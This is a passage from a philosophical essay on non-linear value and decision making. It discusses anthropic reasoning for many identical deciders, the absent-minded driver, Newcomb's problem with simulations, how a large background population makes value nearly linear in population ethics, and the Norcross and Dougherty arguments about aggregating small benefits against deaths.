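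A concave value function avoids this problem. The average of 10√k − 3k over the random number of trades is a concave function of the probability of trading, with a single peak and no other flat point. An instance with this square-root function that uses self-indication and considers its own effect can therefore settle only on the planner's policy.

An instance may still lack a positive reason to follow that policy. If it counts only its own effect, it is indifferent between trading and refusing at the planner's 3.3%, so it has no reason to randomise. If all hundred instances were indifferent and chose to trade, they would lose 200. An instance that counts the joint effect has a reason to randomise, because it sees its choice of probability as determining everyone's.

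But that instance has to decide which instances belong to the group. Suppose each instance sees a different arrangement of stars, which has no bearing on the trade. If it includes only instances with exactly the same evidence, it counts the effect of only its own trade. Under self-sampling, seeing the stars doesn't change its probabilities, because any arrangement is as likely for a lone instance as for a random member of a hundred. It then makes the same mistake as an instance that uses self-sampling and considers only its own effect. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* describes a more complex game in which a halfer who uses evidential decision theory misses the best plan across two distinguishable situations.

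The natural remedy is to include every instance that reasons the same way, whatever stars it sees. Another remedy, known as double halving, is to weight each world by the chance that somebody in it has this particular evidence. A hundred instances are a hundred times as likely as one to include somebody who sees a given arrangement of stars, so the large group's weight rises by a factor of a hundred, and the calculation becomes the same as self-indication with the own effect.

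### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein gave the best-known case in which a single person seems unable to follow the best plan. A man in a bar is planning his drive home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he can spend the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

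If he must either always exit or always continue, he should continue and get 1. If he can randomise, let p be his chance of continuing at each exit. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p².

The best p is 2/3, which gives a value of 4/3. On this plan, he reaches the second exit two times for every three times he reaches the first. So when he is at an exit, he thinks there is a 60% chance that it is the first. If he then works out the best p for the rest of the drive, he gets 1/3. He now wants to abandon the plan, even though he has learned nothing unexpected and his preferences haven't changed.

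Piccione and Rubinstein show that the only policy he would never want to revise in this way is to exit with probability 5/9, which is worth less when judged in advance. His 60% comes from counting visits to exits, as a thirder would. He also assumes that the p he picks now will apply at the next exit too, so he combines self-indication with the joint effect. The table gives the stable policy for each combination.

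| Method | Chance of exiting | Worth in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Counting drives, joint effect | 1/3 | 1.33 |
| Counting visits, own effect | 1/3 | 1.33 |
| Counting drives, own effect | 26% | 1.32 |
| Counting visits, joint effect | 5/9 | 1.19 |

"Counting drives" is the halfer's rule. It divides the probability of each complete drive equally among the exits he reaches on that drive.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the considerations at the bar and on the road differ but that there is no paradox. They argued that the driver at one exit can decide only what to do there, so he should take his behaviour at the other exit as given, while recognising that the same reasoning will apply at both. If he expects to exit with probability 1/3 at the other exit, exiting now is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 and continuing is worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, so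 he has no reason to depart from the plan.

In a companion note, *The Forgetful Passenger*, the same three economists show that counting visits can also give the right answer about bets. A passenger always passes X, reaches Y half the time, and from Y goes on to C half the time. A $30 ticket pays $100 if he ends at C. Buying one ticket at the start loses him $5 on average. But if he can't tell X from Y and buys a ticket at every opportunity, he gains $5 on average, because he buys the second ticket only on journeys where C is still possible.

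The driver values his plan at 4/3 at the bar but at 1.6 when he reaches an exit, so an offer of 4/3 to abandon the trip would look fair before he left and too low at an exit. *Remarks on the absentminded driver* (2003) treats this as a real inconsistency in how he evaluates the plan, but concludes that it gives him no serious reason to break it.

Piccione and Rubinstein disputed that Aumann and colleagues had found the only correct analysis. In their response, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), they ask what "mysterious psychic process" convinces the driver that changing his mind now is no evidence about what he will do in identical circumstances later. They also discuss Itzhak Gilboa's proposal to treat the driver as two separate agents, either of whom may reach the highway first. That game has an extra equilibrium, in which one agent always exits and the other always continues.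 It is worth 2 on average, but a single driver can't use it because he doesn't know which agent he is. For the same reason, a hundred instances without serial numbers can't appoint three of themselves to trade.

They then propose a test in which a computer program gives the driver the best advance policy at each exit. He can type Y to follow it or N to replace it for the rest of the drive. Suppose N installs a rule that continues with probability 1/3. At an exit, typing N looks worth 1.8 and typing Y only 1.6, so he seems to have reason to reject the best policy.

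However, the N key gives him a new way to randomise. If he types N a quarter of the time, the plan is worth 1.375 from the bar, which is more than 4/3. Always typing Y is therefore no longer the best plan, so he is right to be tempted. If he can't randomise his answer, the conflict returns, and Piccione and Rubinstein think the example is most paradoxical without randomisation.

Wei Dai, in a forum post also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*, agrees that the test proposed by Aumann and colleagues has a gap, because neither policy passes if the driver must always exit or always continue. A driver who always continues would do better to exit now, and one who always exits must be at the first exit, where continuing is better. The hundred instances have the same problem at a 5% chance if they can't randomise. Each should refuse if the others trade and trade if the others refuse.

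Dai asks why the driver doesn't just remember or recompute the best plan and carry it out. This always works, but he acknowledges in the discussion that it doesn't use the probability of being at the first exit, so it seems unsatisfying as an account of what the driver should believe.

### Anthropic decision theory

Armstrong accepts that cost and tries to settle what observers should do without first settling what they should believe. His anthropic decision theory uses the probabilities an outsider would assign, the agent's goals and the connections between agents' choices. He calls such a connection a *linking*, and it restricts which combinations of choices the agents can make. A linking is self-confirming if it becomes true whenever all the agents believe it. For identical agents, "we will choose alike" is self-confirming, but "we will choose differently" is not, because agents who believed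 it would still reason their way to the same choice.

An agent that follows the theory accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility given that linking. For the instances, the linking is that they all trade with the same probability. Each instance then does the same calculation as the planner, so it reaches the planner's policy by its own reasoning.

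Armstrong shows that Beauty's goals can change which bets she should take, even without any disagreement about the coin. Suppose that at each awakening she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she cares about total winnings, buying at £x has an expected value of ½(−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x), so she should buy below £2/3, as a thirder would. If she cares about average winnings per awakening, tails counts only once, so she should buy below £1/2, as a halfer would.

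These prices assume that value is linear in money. Suppose instead that her cause starts with £1 and that value is the square root of the cause's total funds. She should then pay up to about 58 pence, compared with 44 pence if she woke only once whichever way the coin landed. Neither 1/2 nor 1/3 explains both prices without the value function. Anthropic decision theory helps someone with non-linear value because it lets them apply the function to the total in each world without having to choose one set of betting odds.

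Self-indication gives no probabilities when the expected number of observers is infinite, as it is under the last section's 1/n² prior. Armstrong's theory still works with infinitely many observers if utilities are bounded.

Armstrong doesn't claim that his theory is the ideal one, and identical agents are its easiest case. Agents with different interests might agree that a linking would help them all but prefer different linkings. They would then need an accepted way to divide the gains, which he doesn't provide. A causal decision theorist can also object that the linking assumes the evidential answer, since one instance's choice doesn't cause the others to choose alike. Armstrong's best reply is that even a causal theorist, if able to set a policy for several copies beforehand, would want them all to accept the linking.

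### Deciders who are only similar

Like-minded people on distant planets are unlikely to be exact copies. In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) ask how far an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) can still reach the policy that would be best to choose in advance. They begin with Newcomb's problem, in which one box visibly holds $1,000 and a closed box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only the closed box. CDT normally recommends taking both boxes, because their contents are already fixed.

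But if the predictor simulates the agent to make its prediction, the agent may itself be the simulation, in which case its choice causes the million to go into the box. Suppose the predictor simulates the agent only half the time and otherwise fills the closed box at random. A thirder thinks the chance of being the simulation is 1/3, because one in three of the agent's possible appearances is in a simulation. A halfer thinks it is 1/4.

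A causal thirder and a causal halfer would both leave the $1,000 for the sake of a million, but they disagree if the closed box might hold only $2,500. Judged in advance, taking only that box adds half of $2,500 and gives up $1,000, a gain of $250. The causal thirder also thinks it worthwhile, since a third of $2,500 is more than two thirds of $1,000. The causal halfer doesn't, since a quarter of $2,500 is less than three quarters of $1,000.

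Cooper and colleagues apply the same method to people who merely resemble one another. In one example, twins face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. One twin must choose twice and does not remember her first choice. Her probability of cooperating is a curved function of her sister's. For a particular curve, the sister can reason as if her twin ran three simulations of her for each choice and usually did what the majority did. The sister should then assign a probability of 1/7 to being herself and 6/7 to being one of the six simulations.

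They prove that suitable beliefs of this general kind make the best advance policy acceptable to a causal decision theorist whenever the others' policies vary smoothly with the agent's own. If the others' policies change in sudden jumps, no reasonable beliefs will do this in some cases. Near-copies that respond gradually therefore cause no special difficulty in principle, but an instance needs to know how many counterparts it has and how closely their choices follow its own.

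### Groups that maximise expected utility and members who do not

The best policy looks irrational in a single instance. With a hundred instances, trading with a probability of 3.3% is better than either always refusing or always trading. An ordinary expected utility maximiser never strictly prefers a lottery between two options to both of the options, so an instance that follows this policy violates the independence axiom when judged by its own choices alone.

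The group follows expected utility theory, since it assigns a fixed value to every total and chooses the policy with the highest expected value. When one instance changes its probability p of trading and the others keep theirs, the expected value changes linearly, as the theory requires. But when all of them change p together, the change is non-linear because the probabilities of the various totals depend on products such as p². The expected value of the absent-minded driver's plan is non-linear for the same reason. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that a single decision maker can always do at least as well without randomising, provided they never return to the same situation without knowing it.

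The same pattern can arise when members take gambles. Suppose two traders choose separately by the same rule, share their money, and want to maximize the expected logarithm of their average wealth. Each starts with wealth of 1. Option A leaves it unchanged, and option B turns it into 10^20 or 10^−100 with equal probability, independently for each trader. If both choose A, the expected logarithm is 0. If both choose B, it falls to about −23.4, because both are ruined with probability 1/4. If each tosses a separate coin to choose between A and B, it rises to about +5.3, because the probability that both are ruined is only 1/16 and a single success still makes them both rich.

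No utility function applied to one trader's results alone could rank the options this way. An outsider who watched only one trader might conclude that the trader's preferences were incoherent, even though the pair share a single, fixed value function. Someone can make the same mistake in the repeated-decision argument by testing an instance's non-linear value on one trade and treating the instance as the whole group.

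How cautious a member should be also depends on the size of the group. Suppose each trader can stake part of their wealth on a fair coin that returns three times the stake or nothing. A lone trader with logarithmic utility should stake 25%. If two such traders share their money and toss separate coins, each should stake about 46%. If ten do so, each should stake about 99.6%. They should never stake everything, because they might lose every toss. But ten traders with a strongly concave value function act almost as if their value were linear.

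## When is non-linear value nearly linear in practice?

In the original example, nobody is safe until the hundred instances act, but real deciders rarely start from zero. If ten billion people are alive and will stay alive whatever the instances do, saving a hundred more raises the total by one part in a hundred million. A smooth curve is almost straight over such a small range. By this local-linearity argument, someone with a non-linear value function can make most small choices as if value were linear.

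### Small steps on a curve

Let V(N) be the value of the N lives that are safe in any case. Saving k more changes the value by

V(N + k) − V(N) ≈ kV′(N) + ½k²V″(N).

V′(N) is the slope of the curve at N, and V″(N) is how fast that slope changes. The first term is proportional to k, so any departure from linearity comes from the second. For the square-root function, 10√N, the second term is k/(4N) times the size of the first, which is one part in 400 million when k = 100 and N = 10 billion.

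| Lives already safe | Value of one more | Value of 100 more | Ratio | Lives that justify a price of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.499 | 41.4 | 83 | 7 |
| 10,000 | 0.0500 | 4.99 | 99.8 | 61 |
| 10 billion | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 99.9999998 | about 60,000 |

When nobody was safe, the verdict on one trade conflicted with the verdict on a hundred at any price between 1 and 10. If ten billion people are safe, the verdicts conflict only within a range of prices a few billionths of the value of a life wide, so a conflict is very unlikely.

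The argument works only if, in addition to value being smooth and the background large, the curvature becomes small relative to the slope as N grows. This happens with the square root and with the bounded function 100n/(n + 9), but not with the exponential function from an earlier section, 100(1 − e^(−n/10)). Although that function is smooth, its slope and curvature shrink at the same rate, so a hundred more lives are worth 10.5 times as much as one, however many people are already safe.

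The approximation also applies to gambles. If a gamble beats a safe option by d lives on average and has a standard deviation of s, the square-root decider accepts it once the background N exceeds about s²/(4d). This threshold varies greatly between gambles. It is about 2,500 cures for the 1% chance of preventing 101 cases of blindness, and the 2.5 × 10^29 lives mentioned earlier for the one-in-a-quadrillion chance of saving a quadrillion and one lives.

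### A constant rate that depends on the background

With ten billion people safe, a further life is worth 0.00005, so every instance refuses to give up 3 for it. The group would refuse too, since a hundred trades would have a net value of about −299.995. The conflict disappears because the trade is now bad at any scale.

Someone who thinks a life is worth more than 3 today will say that the function has the wrong scale. They can multiply the scale by 200,000, so that a further life is again worth 10 when ten billion are safe. One trade is then worth 7, and a hundred trades are worth 700 to within a few millionths. This is probably the best version of the argument for a defender of non-linear value, because the instances can trade without knowing how many of them there are, as long as together they save few lives compared with the number already safe.

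But the instances still need to know the background total. With the larger scale, the value of a further life falls to 3 when about 111 billion lives are safe. That is roughly the number of people who have ever been born, so the choice may depend on whether the total includes the dead. If it does, the number of ancient Egyptians matters again, even though each instance and the whole group now use the same rate.

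The value of each additional life does not affect the choice when both sides of a trade are lives. Saving three people for certain is better than saving two others, however many people exist elsewhere. The value per life matters when lives are traded against another good whose value does not shrink in the same proportion.

### Average utilitarianism in a large world

In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) prove that a large background has a similar effect on many theories of population ethics. An additive theory gives each life a value of its own and adds up these values. Average utilitarianism is not additive, because it judges a world by the average lifetime welfare of everyone in it.

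Suppose the background contains z lives with an average welfare of c, and an option adds m lives with an average of a. The new average differs from c by

m(a − c)/(z + m).

If z is much larger than m, this is almost m(a − c)/z. Every option has the same z, so the ranking depends on m(a − c), the total amount by which the added lives exceed c. Critical-level utilitarianism ranks worlds by that total, with c as the critical level.

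Tarsney and Thomas give an example with ten billion people who each have a welfare of 1. One option raises them all to 2. Another leaves them at 1 and creates n new people with a welfare of 1.5. If nobody else exists, average utilitarianism ranks the first option higher for every n, because the second always leaves the average below 1.5. If ten trillion animals with an average welfare of zero also exist, average utilitarianism ranks the second option higher once n exceeds about 6.68 billion, compared with 6.67 billion for total utilitarianism.

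The resulting rule is linear, but under it a life at exactly the background average adds nothing, and a good life below that average makes the world worse. With a suitable background, adding some number of people with lives barely worth living can be worse than adding people who suffer. Tarsney and Thomas find such results nearly as counterintuitive as the ones that lead people to reject additive theories.

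The critical level also depends on facts that other agents can change. In another of their cases, average utilitarians live in the Milky Way and total utilitarians in the Andromeda galaxy, and the two groups can exchange only messages. The Andromedans could create an astronomical number of creatures with welfare close to zero and send proof. The average utilitarians would then have to act almost like total utilitarians.

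### Which theories converge

Tarsney and Thomas say that theory A converges to theory B if, whenever one option is better than another under B, it is also better under A once the background is large enough. How large the background must be can depend on the options.

| Theory | What it converges to | What stays fixed as the background grows |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | Critical-level utilitarianism | Average welfare, which becomes the critical level |
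| Variable-value views: average welfare, or an increasing function of it, times a bounded concave function of population size | Critical-level utilitarianism | Average welfare, which becomes the critical level |
| Total or average welfare minus a smooth penalty for inequality | An additive theory, usually one that gives extra weight to the worse off | The whole distribution of welfare |
| Weights that fall with a person's rank in welfare but stay above some positive limit | Total utilitarianism, if nobody affected is worse off than the worst-off person in the background | The whole distribution of welfare |
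| Weights that fall towards zero by a fixed percentage with each rank | A theory that gives the worse off absolute priority, so it is separable without being a sum of ordinary numbers | The whole distribution of welfare |

For the first four, they also prove that the two theories converge on how much better one option is than another, relative to other differences in value. The theories therefore tend to agree about expected value too, provided the background is certain to be large enough.

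The bounded function 100n/(n + 9) can serve as the population factor in a variable-value view in this sense, but the square root of the number of lives cannot, because it has no upper limit. But if every new life matches the background average, critical-level utilitarianism gives each one a value of zero, so convergence to it does not show how the original theory ranks different numbers of these lives. In that case, the calculation with V′ and V″ is more informative.

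Spears and Stefánsson (2024), in *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, reach the stronger conclusion that two leading variable-value views are nearly the same as total utilitarianism. They assume a very weak instance of the principle that adding lives worth living does not make a world worse, along with plausible facts about the size and welfare of the population across all time.

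A simple calculation shows why an assumption of this kind is so powerful. Suppose value is average welfare times g(N), where N is the number of lives, and the average is c. Adding a life of welfare w lowers the average if w is below c, so for total value not to fall, g′(N) must be at least (1 − w/c) times g(N)/N. If w is 1% of c, the latest life must add at least 99% as much to g as the average life has. Because g is concave, it must then be nearly linear all the way up to N, which includes everyone who has ever lived.

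### How large the background is

Fewer than ten billion people are alive today, and about 10^11 have ever lived. Most of the background that Tarsney and Thomas count is animals. They assume that at least 10^11 wild mammals were alive at all times in the 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out, and that a tenth of them died each year, which gives 6.6 × 10^17 mammals. A similar estimate for all vertebrates over 500 million years gives 5 × 10^20.

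If a mouse should count for less than a person, mammals can be weighted by lifespan and number of cortical neurons. This reduces the estimate to about 10^13, which is still a thousand times the present human population. Life elsewhere could make the background population far larger, since the universe is at least a hundred times as large as the part we could ever reach. Tarsney and Thomas call the existence of alien civilisations entirely speculative and give it much less weight than the animal estimates.

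Another reply is to count only the people whom the decider can still affect. This excludes past lives, but deciders at different times can then frustrate each other's aims. In a case that Tarsney and Thomas describe, A first adds either one person at welfare 0, who will die before B chooses, or one at −1, who will live later. B then adds either three people at 5 or one at 6. Each maximises average welfare from the time of their own choice onwards. If A adds the person at 0, B ignores that life and adds the one person at 6. To prevent this, A adds the person at −1, which makes B prefer the three people at 5. A and B share a theory and have full information, but they still miss the result both would have preferred, which is the person at 0 and the three at 5.

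Whether the background is large enough depends on what is at stake. Tarsney and Thomas consider a present generation of ten billion with an average welfare of 1 and a future population of 10^17 with an average of 2, which will exist only if humanity avoids a catastrophe. The catastrophe has a 50% probability, and the background has an average welfare of zero. The table uses their results to show how much average welfare the present generation should give up to reduce that probability by one in a billion.

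| Theory | Background | Sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Average utilitarianism | None | 0.000000002 |
| Average utilitarianism | 10^13 | 0.000004 |
| Average utilitarianism | 10^20 | 0.02 |
| Critical-level utilitarianism | Any size | 0.02 |

Average utilitarianism becomes almost linear in the number of future people only when the background population is much larger than the future population. With 10^13 background lives, the theory gives survival 2,000 times as much weight as it does with none. But that weight is proportional to the size of the background, and an even larger future would hardly increase it.

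### When the size of the background is uncertain

Uncertainty about the total number of lives can make expected value rise linearly even when value itself rises in steps. Suppose value rises by 1 only when the total passes a multiple of a thousand. One more life usually adds nothing. But if the decision-maker thinks the total is equally likely to be any distance from the next multiple, one more life has a 1 in 1,000 chance of adding 1, and a hundred more lives have a 100 in 1,000 chance.

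Uncertainty about how many people are safe can also make the linear approximation fail. Suppose a decider with the original square-root function is 99% sure that ten billion people are safe but thinks there is a 1% chance that only a hundred are. The unlikely case accounts for 99% of the expected value of saving one more life. Saving a hundred lives is therefore worth only 83 times as much as saving one, about the same ratio as if the decider were sure that only a hundred people were safe.

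Bounded functions are much more sensitive to a small chance that few other people exist. If the value of n lives is 100n/(n + 9) and ten billion people are safe, one more life is worth about 9 × 10^−18. A one-in-a-billion chance that nobody else exists adds 10^−8 to the expected value of saving that life, which is about a billion times more. The decider then values a hundred lives at only 9.2 times one life, despite being almost certain that the background is huge.

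*Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* makes the same point about average utilitarians. Ava can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand units to each of a thousand others. She believes that 10^18 beings with welfare exist, but assigns a probability of one in a billion to solipsism, the hypothesis that she is the only one. If the others are real, giving raises average welfare by 10^−12. If she is alone, taking the unit raises it by 1, which is an expected gain of 10^−9 given the probability of solipsism. Taking the unit therefore has a thousand times the expected value of giving. The paper shows that some variable-value views have a milder form of this problem.

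Less extreme hypotheses than solipsism can have the same effect. Someone with the same theory might be 99% confident that the universe will eventually contain 10^50 beings with welfare and 1% confident that it will contain only 10^20. A given improvement in total welfare raises the average 10^30 times as much in the smaller universe, so that unlikely possibility would still determine almost every choice.

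Ava's calculation includes only her own act. If she is instead choosing a policy for everyone who reasons as she does, that policy covers many acts in the populous world and one in the solipsistic world. Generosity then has the higher expected value if more than about a thousand of the 10^18 beings face her choice. This is the planner's calculation from the earlier sections, and it answers Ava's problem only if she may count what her counterparts do.

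Independent background risk can also make accepting a favourable gamble stochastically dominate refusing it, as in the case of the Indus Valley. *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion* (2020) shows that anyone who respects dominance must accept an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10 if they also face an independent risk with exponential tails and a standard deviation of just $200. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) constructs a background risk, most of it an ordinary bell curve, with a standard deviation of $3,525 that makes accepting an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10 dominate refusing it.

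These results apply to Buchak's cautious agent as well as to expected utility maximisers, and they don't require a smooth value function. For lives, dominance again requires a background with no worst case, which rules out a plain count of lives because it cannot fall below zero. The results don't address how many lives to give up for some other good.

### Choices too large for the approximation

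Suppose humanity can either grow into a civilisation of 10^100 people with long and happy lives, or take a 10% chance of a civilisation of 10^102 and otherwise go extinct now. If value is linear in the number of people, the gamble has ten times the expected value, but most people would probably think it reckless.

No plausible count of past animals makes this a small step on the curve. If nobody else exists, the bounded function assigns a value of almost 100 to the sure civilisation and almost 10 to the gamble. It ranks the sure civilisation higher until the background population exceeds about 10^101 lives, and the gamble higher after that. The square root function gives less support for refusing the gamble. It assigns the two options equal value if there is no background population, and the gamble slightly more if there is any.

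Few people would accept the gamble even if the numbers were ten billion and a trillion, so they probably aren't refusing just because the exponents, 100 and 102, look almost the same. A more serious difficulty is that most people's reluctance doesn't seem to depend on there being fewer than 10^101 lives elsewhere. They may care about the survival of humanity in particular, which a function of the total number of lives leaves out.

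Small choices can also add up to a large one. Suppose each of many planets with ten billion people can double its population. For a square-root decider, the average gain per planet when all of them double is about 17% below the gain when only one does, whether there are a thousand planets or a trillion. If each doubling requires a sacrifice worth an amount between those two gains, the original conflict returns, and adding more planets of the same kind never removes it. If each planet instead saves just one more life, the saved lives remain one part in ten billion of the total, however many planets there are, so value stays nearly linear.

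The relevant background may be small even when the universe contains many people. *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior* describes a choice between saving Alice and saving Bob when a copy of Alice is already on her way to a distant planet, and counts this as a reason to save Bob, since Alice will have at least one life either way. The number of other people alive makes no difference to that judgement. If copies of the same person have diminishing value, the background for Alice is one copy, and a straight line is a poor approximation to the value curve between one copy and two.

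The local-linearity argument therefore supports acting as if value were linear within a range of choices. It can't show that value is linear, because it starts from a curve and uses only the slope at one point. A linear decider and a decider with a suitably scaled bounded function could agree about every donation they ever make and still disagree about the 10^100 civilisation. *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior* does give a reason to prefer the bounded function. If value is linear in population and the expected population is infinite, expected values do not converge, so linear value doesn't determine which option is better in small choices or large ones.

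## Does repeating a small risk show that many small benefits outweigh a death?

The value functions so far have mostly measured amounts of a single good, such as lives. Many people also believe that no number of mild headaches is as bad as one person's early death. This is an extreme case of non-linear value. If every extra headache were equally bad, enough of them would be worse than any finite loss. So either the total badness of headaches has an upper limit below the badness of one death, or a death is infinitely worse than a headache.

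For someone who maximises expected utility, the infinite version rules out many ordinary activities. Even a tiny chance of an infinite loss is infinitely bad on average, so nobody should drive to a pharmacy for a painkiller, because they might die in a crash. An upper limit on the total value of curing headaches avoids this, because curing the first headache can be worth a small risk of death even if curing a billion is not worth a death. But people make millions of such trips, and somebody will probably die on one of them.

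### Norcross's argument

Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, turns this observation into an argument with two premises:

1. It is better that one person die than that five million people each run a one-in-a-million risk of dying.
2. It is better that five million people each run that risk than that each of them has a moderate headache for 24 hours.

If "better than" is transitive, meaning that A is better than C whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, then one death is better than five million headaches.

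If five million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of death, five die on average. If the risks are independent, the chance that nobody dies is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^5,000,000, or about 0.7%, and the chance of exactly one death is 3.4%. The first premise therefore compares one certain death with a 96% chance of two or more. Someone who cared only whether anybody died could reject it, since a 99.3% chance of at least one death is slightly better than a certain death, but few people think that further deaths don't matter.

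The second premise is easier to dispute. Dougherty (2013), in *Aggregation, Beneficence and Chance*, explains that Norcross begins with one person who may reasonably drive to the pharmacy and then scales up to five million people who each make the trip. This step from one trade to many can fail for someone whose value function has a limit.

For example, let each death count as a loss of 1, and let n cured headaches be worth 0.5n/(n + 100,000). That value never reaches 0.5, so no number of cured headaches outweighs a death. Yet the first cure is worth about 0.000005, five times as much as avoiding a one-in-a-million risk of death.

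| People who take the risk | Expected deaths | Chance that nobody dies | Value of headaches cured | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 99.9999% | 0.000005 | +0.000004 |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 90% | 0.25 | +0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 37% | 0.45 | −0.55 |
| 5,000,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 0.49 | −4.51 |
| 20,000,000 | 20 | 2 in a billion | 0.50 | −19.50 |

Someone with this function can consistently approve of a single trip and reject the second premise. The total is highest when about 124,000 people take the risk, and it falls below zero when more than 400,000 do.

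Isolated instances could defend their choices by saying they did not know how many others there were, but drivers cannot, because everyone knows that millions of people drive. Under the planner's method from the earlier sections, each of the five million people with headaches should then roll a forty-sided die and go to the pharmacy only if one particular number comes up. This is hard to believe, because each of them would gladly take the risk and (leaving other road users aside) each trip affects only the person who makes it. A cured headache is also just as much of a relief if a million other people have been cured. It is much easier to believe that a second copy of the same world adds less than the first.

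### From a death to a headache in small steps

Norcross (1997), in *Comparing Harms*, had already attacked the same view without using risk. Almost everyone agrees that enough mild headaches are worse than one sprained ankle. Likewise, enough sprained ankles are worse than one broken ankle. Norcross extends these comparisons into a chain that reaches death. Some number of severe mutilations is worse than one death, some larger number of lesser injuries is worse than those mutilations, and so on down to mild headaches. By transitivity, some number of headaches is worse than one death.

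Norcross considers two ways to avoid this conclusion. One is claiming that some harm is worse than any number of lesser harms. If that harm is death, then one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe, which he thinks nobody can seriously believe.

The other option is to deny that "better than" is transitive. Norcross discusses Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each step up earns him $10,000 and adds too little current for him to feel the difference, so he always accepts. At 1,000 he is in such pain that he would return all the money to go back to 0. Some philosophers conclude that each setting is better than the one before, although the last is worse than the first. Norcross answers that some steps must have made him less comfortable, even if he could not notice it, because he wasn't screaming at 0 but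 is at 1,000.

Third, a defender of bounded value can reject Norcross's argument without giving up transitivity. Suppose a death has a badness of 100. One mutilation has a badness of 40, and the total for many mutilations approaches 200 but never reaches it. One broken ankle has a badness of 10, and the total for many broken ankles approaches 60 but never reaches it. Enough mutilations are then worse than a death, and enough broken ankles are worse than one mutilation. But the mutilations that outweigh a death have a total badness above 100, which no number of broken ankles can match. Norcross's chain requires broken ankles to outweigh many mutilations together, while the intuitive comparison is between many broken ankles and one mutilation. His argument therefore depends on repetition here too.

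### Dougherty's version

Norcross's argument compares outcomes as better or worse. Many people who refuse to add up headaches think about morality differently, in terms of what a person may do, and some deny that there is any such thing as a better outcome overall. Dougherty wrote a version for them. It concerns two principles:

- **Many-Few:** you may not provide small benefits to many people rather than save someone else's life.
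- **Risk Tolerance:** you may expose someone to a negligible risk of death in order to give that same person a small benefit.

The first explains why you should save a life on one island rather than cure a billion headaches on another if you have only enough fuel to reach one of them. The second explains why you may drive a friend to the airport or serve a guest raw fish.

Suppose someone has swallowed poison and will have a headache and then die. You can bring a reliable antidote that saves them but leaves the headache, or a chancy one that also cures the headache but has a one-in-a-billion chance of doing nothing at all. Dougherty argues as follows:

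1. By Risk Tolerance, you may bring the chancy antidote to one person.
2. If you may bring it to one person, you may bring it to any number of people in turn.
3. If you bring it to enough people, it is nearly certain that about one in every billion will die and that the rest will lose their headaches.
4. If it is wrong to bring about a pattern of benefits and losses, it is wrong to make that pattern nearly certain.
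5. So you may cure the headaches of many people rather than save the lives of a few, which contradicts Many-Few.

A billion patients are not enough for the third step, since there is still a 37% chance that all of them survive. With ten billion patients, that chance falls to about 1 in 22,000.

Dougherty does not say which principle to give up. If we abandon Many-Few, we can again argue for adding up small benefits as utilitarians do. Without Risk Tolerance, we would have to forbid lifts to the airport, sushi and even kissing, which can pass on a fatal disease. He suspects that our intuitions about both may be unreliable, because people are bad at imagining a billion beneficiaries or a one-in-a-billion risk.

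### Whether permission extends to the series

The second step is the obvious one to deny. Dougherty quotes Derek Parfit's view that we can usually ignore a very small chance, but not when people will take that chance a very large number of times. On that view, you may bring the chancy antidote once but not a billion times.

Dougherty replies that it is a mistake to think a small risk can be fine to take once but wrong to take habitually. If you leave home on a Tuesday and wonder whether you left the gas on, he argues, whether you should go back depends only on Tuesday's risk and Tuesday's inconvenience. If the whole series of small conveniences is not worth the whole series of risks, then no single convenience is worth its risk.

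Dougherty adds in a footnote that this assumes the conveniences have linear value for you. He also assumes that one patient's death does not affect how bad another's is. He accepts that two deaths could matter more than twice as much as one if the patients were the last two males of a species, and that risks can build on each other, as when each extra child in a lifeboat doubles the chance that it sinks. The second step therefore holds if benefits and losses simply add up, which someone with non-linear value denies. Dougherty's argument can't refute that person, but it does mean they must explain why one stranger's headache matters less once a doctor has cured another's.

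Another reply is to judge the series as one choice. A doctor who knows that five million patients are coming, each facing a one-in-a-million risk, is choosing a policy that will kill about five of them, and Many-Few forbids that policy. A doctor with one patient is making a different choice and may take the risk.

The difficulty appears when five million doctors each have one patient. If permission depends on how many patients each doctor treats, the doctors are together permitted to cause deaths that a single doctor treating everyone would not be. If it depends on the total number of patients, each doctor's duty to their own patient depends on how many patients are treated by colleagues they have never met. Sometimes each act is permitted but doing all of them is not. For example, you may miss any one of a friend's birthdays but not all of them, because the absences combine to damage one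 friendship. The patients' risks don't combine in this way, since each patient bears a separate risk.

The disagreement would remain even if every doctor knew exactly how many patients there were and what the risk was, so neither reply depends on missing information.

### Unknown victims

Other replies do depend on the fact that nobody knows in advance who will die. On the island, Jones will certainly die if you go elsewhere. With the chancy antidote, each patient has an excellent chance of survival, and receiving it improves each patient's prospects. Dougherty considers the view that you may let someone die for the sake of many small benefits only if doing so is in everyone's interest as things stand when you act. This view would permit giving the chancy antidote and forbid abandoning Jones.

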